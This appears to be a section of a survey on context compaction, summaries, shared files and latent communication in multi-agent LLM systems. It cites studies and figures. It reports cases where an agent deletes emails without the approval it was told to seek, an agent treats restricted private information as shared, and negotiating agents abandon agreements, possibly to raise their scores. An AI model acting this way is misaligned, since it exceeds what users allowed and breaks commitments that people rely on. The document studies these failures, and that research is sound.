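Summaries can help single agents. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that filled in expense reports completed the itemization in 71.0% of tasks with its full history, in 79.0% when it kept only its last five tool calls, and in 91.6% when it also had a summary of the earlier work.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds much less effect in stronger models on long, realistic tasks. For two models with million-token windows, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens hardly changed performance. Earlier compaction should have helped if long histories did serious harm in that range, and hurt if summaries lost a lot. The two effects may have canceled out, but the simplest explanation is that both were small. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not consistently beat the model's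 own summary.

A method that performs well on average can still lose rare but important instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean up a mailbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The summary describes the job as deleting promotional and spam emails and omits the approval rule. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without asking. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the task summary. This preserved more than 90% of them, and agents then complied in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases across three kinds of scenario.

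A summary can also keep a fact but lose the rule attached to it. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports handoffs between agents in which the restriction on who may see private information disappears and the next agent treats the information as shared. Similarly, if the laptop team's "$24,000, including warranties" became "$24,000", the supplier agent could overspend despite having the right number.

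### Why the loss compounds

A summary is hard to write because the model has to write it before it is clear what information the agent will need later. The agent with the table of yes-or-no entries had the same problem. Without information about which entry its partner needed, it had to send the whole table. Tirmazi and colleagues generalize this by proving that the shortest summary sufficient for a set of possible questions is as long as the shortest one-way message that would let another party answer them.

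Actual summaries fall well short of that ideal. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list, and then tested it on that task. The error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors in the same space. This is an extreme case, since few conversations resemble a list of 15,000 items, but it shows that a model can lose nearly all information of one kind even when it has been told which kind of question to expect.

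Each later compaction works on the previous summary, so a detail has to survive every one of them. If each summary keeps a given fact with probability r, the chance that it survives k compactions is

r^k

With r = 0.95, a fact has a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions. With r = 0.90, it has a 35% chance. (This assumes that the losses are independent. In practice, a fact that has survived several summaries is probably prominent enough to survive more.)

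In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, the main cause of handoff loss was that agents summarized earlier summaries. Writing every summary from the full record removed most of the loss.

Summarizing a long history can be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that reducing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 without caching, and that writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Developers would not want to do that at every step, though it may be practical at a few important handoffs. Very long inputs may also make the summary worse. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens tends to produce short and inconsistent summaries.

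An agent that receives a bad summary also has little chance of noticing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that nobody can detect an omission by reading only the compacted text. The supplier agent, for example, has no reason to suspect that a limit was left out.

### Rebuilding the context from a record

Lei and colleagues' MarkovSim avoids chains of summaries by writing its progress to files in a fixed layout. One agent clarifies an engineering problem, another plans the simulation, and a third builds it step by step, writing the operations for each step, checking them, and correcting them if necessary. Each time the third agent switches between these activities, the software normally discards its conversation and assembles a new context from the agent's current position in the work, the plan for the current step, and an inventory of the model built so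 far. The agent can open the files if it needs anything else.

This kept the context small. The third agent began each activity with about 11,000 tokens and never exceeded 55,000, even in a run of 1,144 calls. Of 18 runs on six engineering problems, 16 gave a result within 10% of the published value.

Lei and colleagues did not run the system without the resets, so the 16 successes don't show that the resets improved accuracy. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also had expert help from the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which played the human engineer and corrected their work in 27 of 134 reviews. An earlier simulation system, ALL-FEM, provides some indirect support for resets. Its agents share one growing conversation, and Lei and colleagues cite a report that its model loses track of its constraints as failed attempts fill the context, and may change parameters arbitrarily.

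The design depends heavily on the plan, because the building agent doesn't automatically receive the original specification. In the laptop team, the planner would have to copy the $24,000 limit into every step that involves spending. Checks on single steps can also miss conflicts between steps. One of the two failed runs had a unit mismatch that became apparent only when the agent extracted the final results. The coding agents that failed over a rounding rule had a similar problem, since two pieces of work each looked correct but conflicted with each other.

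### Shared files

A message reaches only its recipients, and if agents keep their full history, it stays in their contexts. A file can hold a single copy of the same information, which agents can open when they need it.

Destefanis and Aste tested this by requiring some coding teams to coordinate through files and letting others choose. The table shows how the requirement changed the number of output tokens.

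| Task | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed (one specification in four parts) | About 25% fewer | About 42% fewer |
| Chained (steps of a pipeline) | About 17% more | About 10% more |

On the distributed task, the rule kept agents from repeating the same information in many direct messages. With eight agents, it saved 36% in one collection of runs and 49% in the other. Agents also reread less, with cached input falling from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million. On the chained task, agents already passed their work along in files, so the rule only added reading and writing. With sixteen agents on a longer chain, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without it.

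Files reduced token use on the distributed task but apparently did not improve the success rate. In a harder version, where two agents held contradictory rules, teams without a coordinator succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with four agents and 18 of 20 with eight, whether files were optional or mandatory. The agents could read the hidden tests in these runs, but files also reduced token use in a repeat that blocked access to the tests.

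Saving a fact in a file helps only if the agent reads the file. The laptop team could keep its limit in a file called "constraints", but the supplier agent would need an instruction to read that file before every order.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Agents can also communicate without text. In latent communication, one model passes some of its internal numbers, such as the key-value cache it builds as it reads, directly to another. The receiver can continue from that cache as though it had read the sender's context itself.

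*Beyond tokens* reviews 18 works on the subject, including Jin and colleagues' system, which used a third to a quarter of the tokens of comparable text-based teams. It used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent, and its average accuracy was 12.0% to 16.5% higher. Fewer tokens don't always mean less time, however. Passing a state is faster only if

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

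where t_saved is the time saved on writing and rereading text, S is the size of the data and B the speed of the connection. The other terms are the times for setting up the transfer, converting the data and loading it into the receiver. Suppose a cache takes up 600 megabytes. A connection that carries 100 megabytes per second needs six seconds to send it, and the receiver might have read the text faster than that. Between two agents on the same chip, the transfer takes almost no time.

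This method does not necessarily shorten the history. If the receiver gets the sender's whole cache, all the old material still competes for attention. But the format may make that material less harmful, since irrelevant sentences reduced the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' model much less when it received them in a cache.

Sending internal states instead of text also has practical obstacles. Two thirds of the reviewed works assume that sender and receiver run the same model, which excludes most teams that mix models. People can't read the messages, so it is hard to find out why a team made a mistake or whether someone tampered with its communication. The survey finds no general advantage over text and suggests sending a short readable message alongside the internal state.

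### When agents need their shared history

Clearing one agent's history can be harmful when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied this in a negotiation game. Two agents buy from a common stock of resources, such as wood and stone, for private projects that need particular combinations. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. Neither scores if their combined purchases exceed the stock. Each game has four rounds, and in half of the 720 games the software reset one agent's context after each round.

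Resets lowered the share of rounds that reached the best possible joint result by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and by 7.7 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with resets. Yao and colleagues think this is because Sonnet usually negotiated for longer before deciding, so it depended less on earlier rounds.

When the two agents' goals were fully compatible, Qwen did better with resets, the opposite of its average result. Agents that remembered the previous round tended to repeat it even if a better deal was available. They made the same purchases in 31 of 51 such cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent had forgotten the previous round. The numbers are small, but the behavior resembles the way single agents imitate earlier replies.

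Giving agents more information at the start did not stop them from repeating poor allocations. When Qwen was paired with GPT-5 Mini, showing both agents all the projects reduced how often they overdrew the stock, from 12.3% of rounds to 8.1%. But the rate at which they repeated a poor allocation rose from 23.1% to 46.7%, apparently because they settled on a plan early and did not revise it.

A shorter history would not have prevented some of the other failures either. In 17.1% of all rounds, a language-model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement made at most ten messages earlier in the same short conversation. Some agents may have broken agreements deliberately for a higher score, but in transcripts that Yao and colleagues read, agents also worked out a new plan without referring to the one they had just proposed.

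In *Context Learning for Multi-Agent Discussion*, Hua, Yue and colleagues (2026) left the history unchanged and added guidance on how to use it. Their agents read all their teammates' messages from the previous round, and a trained component wrote each agent a new instruction for combining them. Hua and colleagues report results 20% to 50% better than existing methods, with at most 10% more running time. The training also rewarded agents for staying close to one another, so the gain may not come from the guidance alone. Still, the agents improved while reading slightly more text, which would be surprising if context length had been the main problem.
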